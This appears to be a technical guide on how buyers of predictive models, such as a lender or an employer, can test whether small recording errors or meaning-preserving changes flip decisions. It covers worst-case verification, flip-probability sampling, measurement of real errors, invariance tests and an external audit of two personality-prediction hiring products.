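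Strict proofs are not yet possible for large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, for very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen from tests, so its certificates are not strict proofs. Raising that factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the false certificates found in testing but lowered the headline success rate from 54 to 40 per cent.

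### Estimating the distance from slopes

Weng and colleagues proposed the CLEVER score, which takes less computation. If the model's score can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the nearest flip must be at least the margin divided by L away. Under the lending formula, L is 1.47 everywhere, which gives the exact answer of 0.19. In a neural network the slope varies, so the tester needs the steepest slope within some radius of the record.

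CLEVER estimates the steepest slope near a record by sampling. The program picks random points around the record in batches, calculates the slope at each point and keeps the steepest from each batch. It then fits a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to estimate the steepest slope, which the sampling might have missed. In experiments, Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 slopes for each image and each alternative class. CLEVER caps the score at the sampling radius because the estimated slope might not apply further out, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains.

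The score is only an estimate of a lower bound, so it guarantees nothing. Weng and colleagues compared it with the distances to flips that attack programs had found in three image classifiers. On two of them, the score exceeded the distance for at most 4 per cent of images. On the third, it did so for up to 25 per cent, although usually by a small amount. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, still presents the method as a way to estimate local slopes.

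CLEVER normally calculates slopes from the network's internals. A buyer who receives scores could approximate each slope by changing one attribute at a time, but for three attributes that takes four queries per point, or about two million for one applicant at the original settings. Comparing the scores of pairs of sampled points would take fewer queries. Weng and colleagues tried an older method of that kind and found that its estimates of the safe distance were far too high. For one image network it gave an average of 0.148, although an attack had already changed predictions at an average distance of 0.023.

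The method also fails for trees. The lender's tree jumps at an income of 0.45, but every sampled slope is 0, so the calculation would set the safe distance to the full sampling radius, however large, instead of 0.05.

### Searching with queries alone

A buyer with black-box access can search directly for the nearest flip, even if the model returns only decisions. One way is to start from a refused applicant and move towards the approved one. Suppose the refused applicant has an income of 0, a debt ratio of 0.5 and an account age of 0. The lender tests points on the line between the two records, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the change in decision. It finds the change about a third of the way from the approved applicant to the refused one, at a distance of 0.20 from the approved applicant. The nearest flip is therefore at most 0.20 away, and the true minimum is 0.19.

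More elaborate programs search in many directions. Sharma and colleagues' CERTIFAI (2020), as Scher and Trügler describe it, uses a genetic algorithm and scores each record by its distance to the closest counterfactual. The algorithm starts with a varied set of altered records, keeps the closest ones that flip the decision, mixes and modifies them to make new ones, and repeats. The search doesn't use slopes, so it works for trees as well as networks.

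If a search finds a flip, the buyer can confirm it by sending the two records to the model. If it finds none, a flip may still exist that the search missed. In the 2026 competition, an entrant called SobolBox searched for counterexamples while treating the networks as black boxes. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, it found counterexamples in 42 of the 47 cases that had them. On the sentence classifier, which has 30 inputs, it found them in 203 of 662, so a buyer relying on it would have seen no flip in more than two-thirds of the unstable cases. SobolBox had an average of 20 seconds per case on the classifier and might have found more with longer.

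More queries reduce the risk of missing a flip but can't remove it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that a verifier with only black-box access may, in the worst case, have to query a number of inputs proportional to the size of the whole domain before it can guarantee anything. The model could flip on a single record that the tester never tried. With 23 attributes of ten possible values each, the domain contains 10²³ records. A buyer whose search finds no flip should therefore report "no flip found", with the number of queries and the limits of the search, rather than a safe distance.

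### Objections to the worst-case approach

A proof requires access to the model's internals, which buyers rarely have. The vendor can run the verifier itself or let an outside assessor do so under a confidentiality agreement, while the buyer specifies the records, the distance and the limits. The buyer has to take a proof on trust more than a counterexample, which it can check by querying the model. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition.

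The vendor may also verify something other than the product it sells. For one set of problems in the competition, the original system used several networks in sequence, and the first chose which one to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so the problem-setters trained a single larger network to replace them. A proof about such a substitute doesn't cover the original system. The buyer should also ask whether the proof includes the steps that fill in missing values and standardise the attributes.

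Another complaint is that the nearest record that flips the prediction may be one that could never occur. If the lender calculates the debt ratio from income, lowering income without changing the ratio makes sense only if the debts fell too. Security researchers have long disagreed about how much such cases matter. According to Scher and Trügler, Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples might be too improbable to arise by chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues disputed this a year later. The tester can exclude impossible values and recalculate linked attributes during the search. Even without those precautions, the problem affects only counterexamples, because a proof that covers all the realistic records is still valid if it also covers some impossible ones.

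A search limited to possible records can still find a smallest change that is unlikely to occur. Scher and Trügler's main criticism is that the distance to a flip alone cannot give its probability. Defenders of the worst-case view can accept this where applicants adjust their own records, because applicants can deliberately make a change that would be unlikely to happen by chance. The criticism is stronger for clerical errors, which are not deliberate.

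A guarantee for one applicant does not extend to the next. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is part of a line of research that seeks a guarantee for all inputs, but a lender may not need one. In the 2026 competition, the leading tools settled many of the collision-avoidance cases within a few seconds each. If the lender's model is as small as the collision-avoidance models, the vendor could check each application as it arrives and send any without a proof of stability to a human.

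## Estimating how often realistic errors alter the output

The lender's applicant is 1.38 standard deviations of recording error from the nearest refusal, but the lender may care more about how often its own errors would reverse the approval, which the third approach estimates. Its supporters treat stability as a probability, so a flip that takes one misread payslip counts against a model far more than one that takes a one-in-a-billion coincidence.

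The flip probability of a record x is

P = ∫ L(x, x′) p(x′) dx′.

Here x′ is a perturbed copy of the record, and L is 1 if the model gives the copy a different decision and 0 otherwise. The perturbation distribution p gives the probability density of each possible copy, so the integral is the probability that a perturbed copy gets a different decision. Scher and Trügler report 1 − P, which they call real-world-robustness. They let p differ from record to record, since a temperature sensor may be less precise on hot days and a percentage close to 100 cannot rise much further.

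### The applicant's flip probability

If the errors follow bell curves, the lender can calculate the flip probability from its formula. An income error with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives z a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The margin of 0.28 is 1.75 standard deviations, and a bell-shaped error is at least that large in the unfavourable direction 4.0 per cent of the time. For independent errors, the squares of the standard deviations they give z add up, so all three errors together give z a standard deviation of √(0.16² + 0.12² + 0.03²) = 0.202.

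| Errors | Standard deviation of z | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 0.16 | 4.0% |
| Debt ratio only | 0.12 | 1.0% |
| All three, independent | 0.202 | 8.3% |
| All three, correlation of −1 between the income and debt-ratio errors | 0.282 | 16% |
| All three, correlation of +1 between the income and debt-ratio errors | 0.05 | about 1 in 100 million |

Three independent errors flip the decision more often than the single errors do in total, because many flips come from two moderate errors, neither of which would be enough alone. The last three rows use the same errors for each attribute and differ only in how the errors are correlated. The correlation is close to −1 if the lender calculates the debt ratio from income and most of its mistakes are in the income. A lender that assumed independent errors would estimate the flip probability at about half its true value.

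### Sampling with queries alone

A buyer can estimate the same probability without the formula. In Scher and Trügler's method, the tester writes a program that generates N sets of random errors according to p, applies each set to a separate copy of the record, and calculates the share of copies that get a different decision. Suppose the first set lowers the applicant's income by 0.25, raises the debt ratio by 0.07 and raises account age by 0.05. The score falls to 0.011, so the applicant is still approved. The second set lowers income by 0.3, raises the debt ratio by 0.05 and lowers account age by 0.1. This brings the score to −0.05, which flips the decision. If the decision flips for 83 of 1,000 copies, the estimated probability is 8.3 per cent.

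The standard error of this estimate is

√(P(1 − P) / N).

The sampling error in the applicant's estimated flip probability is 2.8 percentage points with 100 queries, 0.9 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. A hundred queries are enough to distinguish this applicant from one whose decision flips half the time, but not from one whose decision flips 5 per cent of the time.

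The method works for any model that the buyer can query, and it captures interactions between inputs without a separate search for them. With the extra rule that subtracts 0.3 when income is below 0.4 and the debt ratio is above 0.15, the flip probability rises from 8.3 to about 12 per cent. If the lender instead uses the tree that drops from 0.28 to −0.10 at an income of 0.45, the flip probability is 40 per cent, because an income error of only −0.05 is enough to change the decision. The applicant's score is 0.28 in all three cases, so a buyer cannot infer the flip probability from the score.

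The confidence figure that many classifiers return with each answer is also a poor estimate of how often errors would change that answer. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared several ways of estimating the probability that random noise leaves an image classifier's answer unchanged, and confidence was the least accurate. It did well for very small noise only because nearly all answers were stable and the model was nearly always confident. The confidence for a given input stays the same whatever size of error is being considered, so it cannot track a probability that depends on that size.

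For a categorical attribute, the tester needs a transition matrix. Each row of this table corresponds to a recorded value and gives the probabilities of keeping it or replacing it with each other value. If the row for "employee" gives 97 per cent to "employee", 2 per cent to "self-employed" and 1 per cent to "unemployed", the program changes the entry in about 30 of every 1,000 copies. A buyer has no reason to assume that the matrix is symmetric, although Scher and Trügler describe these matrices that way, because clerks may often enter self-employed people as employees and hardly ever do the reverse.

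If the output is a number, L is 1 when the output changes by more than the chosen tolerance. Suppose the lender uses z to set the interest rate. With a tolerance of 0.2, the three independent errors change the output 32 per cent of the time, and with a tolerance of 0.4, 5 per cent of the time. A tester could get almost any result by adjusting the tolerance, so it should be based on a change that matters to the business, such as the change in z that moves a customer into another price band.

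### Why the nearest flip ranks records differently

Under the lending formula, the distance to the nearest flip determines the flip probability if the lender measures straight-line distance in standard deviations of independent, bell-shaped errors. A distance of 1.38 then always means a flip probability of 8.3 per cent, and a greater distance always means a lower probability. Scher and Trügler show that this relationship does not hold when the border between the two decisions is curved or has corners.

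Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income is above one cutoff and whose debt ratio is below another. Applicant A is 1 error standard deviation inside the income cutoff and far from the debt cutoff, so the probability that an error flips the approval is 16 per cent. Applicant B is 1.2 standard deviations inside both cutoffs. B's flip probability is higher, at 1 − 0.885² = 22 per cent, because an error in either income or debt ratio can lead to a refusal. Ranking the applicants by distance to the nearest cutoff would wrongly place B as the more stable.

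Scher and Trügler also reject replacing distance with the probability density at the nearest flip, which would take account of which errors are common. Their reason is that the density at one point doesn't show how much of the surrounding region also flips. If B were 1 standard deviation inside both cutoffs, the nearest flips for A and B would have the same density, but B's flip probability would be 29 per cent, nearly twice A's.

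They then tested whether the two rankings differ for real classifiers. One was a random forest, made up of ten decision trees that vote, trained to tell apart two kinds of iris from flower measurements. The other was a neural network for the Ionosphere data, which consists of radar readings with 32 numeric attributes. For each test record, they drew 10,000 errors from a bell-shaped distribution and compared the flip probability with the distance to the nearest flip that a search program had found. On both datasets, the two measures ranked some records differently. Many records had flip probabilities close to 0, whatever their distance, because moving a record further from the border makes hardly any difference once it is well clear.

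The two measures also agreed best at one particular error size for each classifier. A buyer cannot count on its own errors being that size, because their size depends on how it collects its data rather than on the classifier. When the team replaced independent errors with randomly correlated ones of the same total variance, the results changed for the iris forest but hardly changed for the Ionosphere network.

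These errors were invented for illustration, so the two experiments show that the rankings can differ but not how much this would matter in practice. Scher and Trügler's third experiment used estimates of real errors. They trained a small neural network to predict whether visibility at the airport of Graz, in Austria, would be below 10 km. Its inputs were ten weather variables for every hour of 2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 25 km. For each hour, ERA5 gives a best estimate and ten alternative versions of the weather, whose spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. Each version covers all ten variables, so the team could estimate the size of the errors and the correlations between them for every hour.

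The flip probability was close to 0 for a large share of the hours and never above 50 per cent. A forecaster could therefore use most of the predictions without worrying about errors in the weather data, and pick out the few that were sensitive to them. The distance to the nearest flip could not have shown this, because it doesn't account for how uncertain the weather was in each hour.

The 50 per cent result is less remarkable than it may sound, because a linear model with symmetric errors can never exceed that figure. The recorded values lie on one side of the border, and at least half the errors leave them there. A curved border can produce higher figures, for instance when a record sits in a narrow strip of approvals between two regions of refusals, so the result suggests that the network had few such strips. The error estimates are also incomplete, because ten versions of ten variables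 always leave at least one combination of the variables that is the same in every version. The team's calculation treated that combination as if ERA5 recorded it without error.

Scher and Trügler repeated each calculation 20 times and found correlations above 0.999 between the runs, which they took as evidence that 10,000 draws were enough. This evidence is convincing for ranking records whose flip probabilities range from 0 to 50 per cent, but weaker for very stable records. For a flip probability of 0.1 per cent, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points, about a third of the probability.

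### Models with many attributes

The standard error of a flip probability depends only on P and N, not on the number of attributes, just as a pollster needs about the same number of respondents in a large country as in a small one. Scher and Trügler warn that sampling is "bound to fail" for models with many attributes, because exploring the whole region around a record would take a huge number of draws. Estimating a proportion doesn't require exploring the whole region, however. Han and colleagues make the same point, although they needed about 10,000 draws per image in practice. The formula accounts for that number, since 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

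Scher, one of the two, later helped produce evidence against the warning. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, compared sampling with an exact calculation for decision trees that classify handwritten digits. They shrank the images to various sizes, up to 10 × 10 pixels, so the trees had up to 100 attributes. With a million draws per image, the two methods' results first differed in the third decimal place, and they agreed as well with 100 attributes as with nine. The test was easier than it looks, because the trees for the largest images had at most five levels and so could use no more than 31 attributes. The standard error, however, doesn't depend on this experiment.

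Other parts of the work get harder as the number of attributes grows. A tester who describes bell-shaped errors needs a standard deviation for each attribute and a correlation for each pair, which means three correlations for the lender's model, 253 for a model with 23 attributes and 4,950 for one with 100. Small errors also accumulate. If each of 100 attributes has an independent error of 0.1, a typical copy lies one unit away from the original, so slightly misjudging every error can change the result considerably. Scher and Trügler suggest describing the errors along a few main directions where attributes tend to err together, but they acknowledge that this cannot work for errors independent of each other.

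### Calculating the probability without sampling

Someone with access to a tree model's rules can calculate the flip probability exactly, because the rules divide the possible records into boxes and the model gives the same answer throughout each box. Schweimer and Scher's program finds the boxes from the cutoffs in the rules, classifies the centre of each, and adds up the probabilities that the record, once errors are included, falls in each box with the original answer. The flip probability is one minus that sum. The lender's tree has only two boxes, and the calculation gives the 40 per cent above.

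For a model with several trees, the program has to combine the cutoffs from all of them before it forms the boxes. Averaging each tree's results would be wrong, because how often the combined vote flips depends on whether the trees flip under the same errors.

The number of boxes limits the method. Adding one to each attribute's number of cutoffs and multiplying the results gives the number of boxes, so 23 attributes with four cutoffs each produce 5²³, or about 12 million billion. Even a forest of five small trees with 25 attributes took between 153 and 927 seconds per image. Schweimer and Scher reduced this to between 1 and 99 seconds by ignoring boxes outside a region that contains 99 per cent of the errors, which can change the result by at most one percentage point. They report that large forests still need more storage than is available. The method is therefore most useful to a vendor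 with a small model, or for checking that a sampling program works.

Neural networks have no such boxes, so Han and colleagues approximate them with a linear model, for which the answer is known. Their simplest estimator, the Taylor estimator, takes the margin and the slopes at the record and treats the model as if those slopes held everywhere nearby. With two classes and equal, independent errors of size σ, the probability of no flip is

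Φ(margin / (σ × steepness)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t standard deviations, and the steepness is the fastest rate at which the score changes per unit of distance. With more than two classes, the calculation also has to avoid double-counting errors that carry the record across several borders at once. A second estimator averages the scores and slopes of several noisy copies before doing the same calculation, which makes it more accurate for larger errors.

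Both estimators were close to the sampled values for small errors. Making 10,000 draws for each of 50 images took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds and the averaged one, which needed only five copies per image, took 6 seconds. The paper's text reports speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, but these timings imply about 600 and 200.

The estimators normally need the network's internals for the slopes, but a buyer can get a rough equivalent from single changes. For a nearly linear model, the distances to the flip for the separate attributes are enough. For the applicant they are 1.75, 2.33 and 9.33 error standard deviations, and

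1 / √(1/1.75² + 1/2.33² + 1/9.33²) = 1.38,

which again corresponds to 8.3 per cent. This takes a few dozen queries and works even if the vendor returns only decisions. It assumes independent errors, and it misses interactions, so it would still give 8.3 per cent with the extra rule in place. For the lender's tree, with its slopes of 0, Han and colleagues' estimators would find no risk of a flip where the true figure is 40 per cent.

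### Rare flips

Plain sampling requires many queries when flips are rare. An applicant with a score of 0.75 has a flip probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a tester who tries 1,000 copies will see no flip nine times out of ten. To estimate the probability to within about a tenth of its value, the tester would need a million queries. Such a rare flip may not matter for one loan, but a lender that decides a million such applications a year would get about 100 of them wrong.

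Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The program starts with, say, 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of the record and finds the score that the lowest tenth fall below. For the applicant with a score of 0.75, that is about 0.49. It keeps only the copies below that score, duplicates them until it has 1,000 again, and randomly changes each one so that they are no longer identical. It accepts a change only if the score stays below 0.49, and it favours likely errors over unlikely ones, so the new copies follow the perturbation distribution restricted to scores below 0.49.

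The program then repeats the process. A tenth of the new copies score below about 0.28, a tenth of the next set below 0.13, and about a tenth of the last set below 0, where the decision flips. Multiplying the four fractions gives 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the program tries ten random changes per copy at each level, it uses about 31,000 queries. In the best case, where the changes make the copies fully independent, the typical error is about 19 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 queries for the same accuracy.

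The process would never end for a record that cannot flip, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report 0. That 0 is a statistical judgement, not proof that the record cannot flip. If the program finds flips, it returns the flipped records so the lender can see which combinations of errors caused them.

A buyer can run the method with queries alone, but only if the vendor returns a score, because "approve" and "refuse" leave no intermediate levels. The lender's tree has the same problem because it gives only two scores. A model that adds up hundreds of trees has many more levels, so the problem should be smaller. *gRoMA* (2023), a paper on measuring robustness across a whole network, cites *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021) by Tit, Furon and Rousset.

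An older alternative, importance sampling, draws errors mostly from the region where flips are likely and then weights each draw to correct for this. To use it safely, the tester has to know all the most likely ways the record can flip. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried importance sampling on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with two layers of 20 units each, and found a huge number of such ways. Scher and Trügler's worry about many attributes is justified here. The number of attributes doesn't affect the error of plain sampling, but a large number can rule out some of the methods that testers turn to when plain sampling would take too many draws.

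### Errors scaled to the data

All these methods depend on the perturbation distribution. A common objection is that testers guess it, and many do. Scaling the noise to each attribute's spread, as Prakash R and colleagues do, is convenient because every buyer has the necessary data, but an attribute can vary widely between customers and still be recorded exactly. For the lender's applicant, noise of 10 per cent of the spread in every attribute gives a flip probability of 2.9 per cent, and noise of 20 per cent gives 17 per cent. The lender's actual errors give 8.3 per cent, and the tester could not tell from the data which percentage to choose.

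The team also offers an adaptive version that adds less noise to records in crowded parts of the data and more in sparse parts. It divides each attribute's values into bins with equal numbers of records and scales the noise to the spread within each bin. For numeric attributes in the Taiwanese credit card data, this lowered the average movement of the output by about 70 per cent for each of the three models. The choice of noise therefore strongly affects the result, and it can even change which model looks worst. With noise in the numeric attributes alone, at 5 per cent of the spread, the boosted trees moved most. When the team also changed customers' sex, education and marital status, the neural network moved most, because it relied more heavily on those attributes. A buyer comparing the two models would need to know how often its clerks record these attributes incorrectly.

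Prakash R and colleagues summarise the results differently from Scher and Trügler. They perturb each record 100 times, take the root mean square of the changes in the output (the square root of the average squared change), and average this over all records. This measures how far the output moves, regardless of whether it crosses the decision threshold. Under the lending formula, the root mean square change is 0.202 for every applicant, including the one with a score of 0.75, whose decision almost never flips. A buyer who receives scores can calculate both this measure and the flip probability from the same queries.

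### Curves over a range of error sizes

A tester who doesn't know the size of the errors can try a range of sizes. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, did this for five datasets, raising the noise from 0 to 1 standard deviation of each attribute in steps of 0.01. At each step they perturbed the data repeatedly and recorded the level that the network's prediction error stayed below 95 per cent of the time. Their robustness curve plots this level, divided by the error on the unperturbed data, against the size of the noise. They also ran tests that gave each value only a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of being perturbed, which is closer to how clerical mistakes occur.

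For a network that diagnoses breast cancer, the prediction error doubled when the noise reached 0.30 standard deviations, or 0.61 if the noise affected only a quarter of the values. For a network that diagnoses heart disease, the error had not quite doubled even at a full standard deviation. Levene and Harris fit an S-shaped growth curve to the results and use it to rank the datasets, but a buyer should be wary of that ranking because it compares only the shapes of the curves, not their heights. It therefore ranks a model of cancer death rates first, although that model's error doubled at a noise level of 0.05, and the heart disease network fourth out of five.

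The curves require labels, because they show prediction error. Levene and Harris also define a version that compares each output with the unperturbed output, and a buyer can do the same with flips. If the lender's three errors are independent and it multiplies them all by the same factor, the applicant's curve looks like this:

| Size of errors compared with the lender's estimate | Flip probability |
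|---|---|
| Half | 0.3% |
| Equal | 8.3% |
| One and a half times | 18% |
| Double | 24% |

A lender that sends every application with a flip probability above 5 per cent to a human would send this one too, unless its errors were much smaller than it thinks. For an applicant with a much larger margin, the curve might stay below 5 per cent throughout, and then the exact size of the errors wouldn't matter. The lender can therefore use the curve to see which applicants require it to know its errors more precisely.

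### Measuring the buyer's own errors

The better answer to the objection is to measure the errors, which a buyer can often do with a few hundred records and no labels. The simplest way is to measure the same thing twice. The lender might take payslips from two ordinary months for each of 50 applicants and compare the two incomes. Both contain an error, so the variance of the difference is twice the variance of a single error:

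error standard deviation = standard deviation of the differences / √2.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.283, the error is 0.2. With n pairs, the uncertainty of this estimate is about 1/√(2n) of its value, or 10 per cent for 50 pairs. If all the lender's estimates were out by 10 per cent in the same direction, the applicant's flip probability would be either 6.2 or 10.4 per cent instead of 8.3. If the lender repeats every attribute for the same applicants, it can also estimate the correlation between the errors in income and the debt ratio from their differences.

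Repeated measurements have two weaknesses. If an applicant's income changed between the two months, the lender will mistake the change for an error. And if both measurements contain the same error, for example because both payslips leave out the same annual bonus, the difference between them won't show it. To find these errors, the lender has to check some records against a better source, such as tax returns.

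For values that clerks copy from forms, the buyer can have two clerks enter the same forms independently (double data entry). If they disagree about employment status on 60 of 1,000 forms, and each is equally careful, each clerk makes a mistake on about 3 per cent of the 1,000 forms. Someone then checks the 60 forms to see which clerk was right, which gives the numbers for the transition matrix. Double entry misses cases where both clerks misread the same handwriting in the same way, and it doesn't detect mistakes the applicant made in filling in the form.

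To find out whether the correct record would have received a different decision, the buyer needs the probability of each true value given the recorded one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the clerks enter 20 of them as employees but make no mistakes about the other 900. The probability that a record is wrong is then 0 per cent if it is marked "self-employed" and 2.2 per cent if it is marked "employee". A matrix that gives the probability of each recorded value given the true one would lead the test to change a fifth of the records marked "self-employed", although all 80 are correct, and none of the 920 marked "employee", although 20 are wrong. The same applies to numbers when the errors mostly run one way. If payslips tend to understate income, the test should mostly raise the recorded figure.

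Measuring errors also shows how they are distributed, which can matter more than their size. Suppose the lender finds that 96 per cent of its recorded incomes are exactly right and that the rest contain large errors with a standard deviation of 1. Over all records, the error still has a standard deviation of 0.2. For the applicant with a score of 0.28, the flip probability from income errors is then 1.5 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent under a bell curve. For the applicant with a score of 0.75, it is 0.7 per cent, compared with about 1 in 700,000. Assuming a bell curve would therefore overstate the flip probability for the borderline applicant and greatly understate it for the applicant further from the threshold.

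The buyer can use the errors it found instead of assuming a shape for their distribution. If it has checked 500 records against a better source, the program can make each copy of the record under test by picking one of the 500 at random and applying all of that record's corrections. This keeps together errors that occurred in the same record, and if most of the checked records were correct, most copies will be unchanged. It works less well for rare errors, since a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 records will probably not be among the 500.

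The buyer cannot measure some errors until it uses the model, and Scher and Trügler acknowledge that the errors in use may differ from those in the test. A new form or a new supplier of credit files can suddenly change them. Until it has measurements, the lender can report the applicant's flip probability as a range, from 8.3 per cent if the errors are independent to 16 per cent if every income error also shifts the debt ratio. Asking how the debt ratio is calculated may be enough to show which figure is closer to the truth.

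## Testing with changes that leave the meaning the same

The first three approaches are based on how far a change moves the numbers or how often it happens. Supporters of the fourth think a test should use changes of any size that leave the meaning of a record the same. Suppose the lender's form accepts pay by the year or by the month. An applicant who enters £3,000 a month instead of £36,000 a year changes both the number and the unit but reports the same income. Mistyping £36,000 as £30,000 changes only one digit, but the lender may be right to decide differently on the lower figure.

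On this view, someone who knows the business should say which records are equivalent, and the tester should check that the system treats them alike. A laboratory may report the same blood glucose as 126 mg/dL or 7.0 mmol/L. The code for type 2 diabetes without complications is 250.00 in an older American coding system and E11.9 in its successor. A job applicant may send the same résumé as a PDF or a Word file, and two clerks may describe the same job in different words.

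This approach needs neither a distance measure nor a perturbation distribution. If two records mean the same thing and only one decision can be right, different decisions show that one is wrong, though not which. A vendor can blame some flips in a perturbation test on unusually large recording errors, but it can hardly argue that an applicant should be refused for entering monthly instead of annual pay.

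The input has to contain enough information to show that the records are equivalent. If a model takes glucose in mg/dL and receives only the number 7.0 from a reading in mmol/L, it will treat a slightly high level as a dangerously low one, and the sender is at fault. The tester should therefore change the unit field along with the value.

### Three expectations a test can state

The strictest test requires the output to stay unchanged. The lender can demand this for a change of file format, which does not affect the applicant's details.

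Other equivalent records differ slightly because of rounding, so the tester should expect the output to stay within a tolerance. If the form takes monthly pay in whole pounds, converting a salary can shift the annual figure by up to £6. Income has a standard deviation of £15,000 across applicants, so a £6 shift changes standardised income by 0.0004 and the score z by about 0.0003. The lender could set a tolerance of 0.001 and treat any larger change as a fault.

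A test can also change a record's meaning and check that the output moves in the expected direction. For example, adding a debt to an application should lower the score. These tests measure sensitivity, and they can catch a model that approves everybody, which would pass every test of equivalent records. They catch it only if they require a minimum change, because that model would also pass a test that just forbids the score from rising. Under the lending formula, raising the debt ratio by 0.5 lowers z by 0.6, so the lender might require z to fall by at least 0.3.

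Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh made tests of this kind popular in 2020 with CheckList, a method for testing language software. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits them with formalising the principle that a change of wording should not change the output. CheckList calls such checks invariance tests. For a program that judges whether a message is positive or negative, one invariance test swaps the name of a city in a complaint to an airline. CheckList also has directional tests, such as adding an insult to the complaint, which should not make the program rate it as more positive. A third type uses simple cases with known answers, so it needs labels. The other two need only the program's outputs, so Ribeiro's team could run them on commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

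### An audit of two hiring products

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict job applicants' personalities, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. A buyer could run a similar test, since the researchers bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 and saw only the outputs. Both products score applicants on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, and Humantic AI also scores five traits from another model of personality. Employers can use the results to rank candidates.

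The team had no way of knowing anyone's true personality, so it tested the vendors' own assumptions. Both products let an employer compare one candidate's score from a résumé with another's from a LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if the two sources give similar results for the same person. The team drew up a list of such assumptions and varied five things:

- the file format of the résumé
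- whether the résumé contained a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile
- whether the score came from a résumé or from a social media profile
- when the product scored an unaltered input
- when the applicant produced the input, by scoring the same person's profile again months later

The participants were 94 graduate students in computing and data science at New York University. Of these, 92 supplied a LinkedIn address, 89 a résumé and 32 a Twitter account. For each trait, the team calculated the rank correlation between the scores from the two versions. This correlation is 1 if both versions put the participants in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Psychologists call this kind of consistency reliability. Following a standard textbook on psychological testing, the team set 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

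| What changed | Crystal: lowest and highest correlation | Humantic AI: lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 (27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn) |
| Same résumé, scored about a month later | identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
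| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

A correlation can miss a shift in everyone's scores. If one file format lowered every score by two points, the order would stay the same, but fewer applicants would pass a fixed cutoff. So the team also tested whether one version tended to score higher than the other. Adding a LinkedIn link significantly shifted scores on five of Humantic AI's nine traits, even under the stricter of two corrections for running many tests. Crystal's scores showed no significant shifts.

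The file-format result is the clearest evidence of a fault, because a PDF and its plain text contain the same words. For two applicants, Crystal's steadiness score was about 30 for the text and about 60 for the PDF, and for two others it was the reverse. Crystal's scores fell into clusters with gaps between them, so a small change could move a person from one cluster to another. However, Crystal scored the PDFs four months before the text files, so an update in between could have affected the comparison. Rhea and colleagues discount this because Crystal gave identical scores a month apart, but that doesn't rule out an update during the rest of the four months. A buyer can avoid this problem by submitting all versions on the same day.

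The other results are harder to interpret. A résumé and a LinkedIn profile usually differ in content, so low correlations between their scores count against the vendors mainly because the products treat the two as interchangeable. A LinkedIn profile may also change over eight months because its owner changed jobs.

The correlations do not show how many applicants would get a different decision. If the scores follow bell curves and an employer keeps the top half, a rank correlation of 0.95 means that about 10 per cent of applicants get a different decision when the version changes, and 0.90 means about 14 per cent. Crystal's lowest correlation for file format would mean about 19 per cent, and its lowest for résumé against LinkedIn about 42 per cent, when chance alone would give 50. These figures are rough because Crystal's scores did not follow a bell curve, but they suggest that even the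 desirable standard is lenient. An employer that knows its cutoff should count the changed decisions directly.

The audit also found that one test of Humantic AI could affect the next, a fault that was not on the list. When the product received a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it stored the connection and returned the same personality profile whenever the address appeared again, even in a document that was otherwise blank. The connection worked in both directions, and a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" changed the score of the LinkedIn profile connected to it. To prevent such carry-over, the team removed names and contact details from the résumés it used in later experiments with the product. A buyer can check for it by sending the first record again at the end of the test.

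Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined to stay independent, and it could not rule out that the vendor changed the product in response to the audit. The team also left out inputs for which Humantic AI returned no profile. A buyer should count these separately, because an applicant who gets a score from one file format and nothing from another has been treated differently. The audit had few participants, who were similar to each other, and the team did not test the products' "job fit" and "match" scores, so the results cannot show how often an employer would have made a different choice.

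### The fields of a prompt

The same method works for a language model if the tester treats each field of the prompt (the text sent to the model) as an attribute. Suppose the lender asks a language model to read each application and answer "approve" or "refuse". The prompt might contain an instruction, the applicant's description of their job, the figures from the credit file and a sentence specifying the answer format. The tester can reword only the job description, then restore the original wording and list the figures in a different order.

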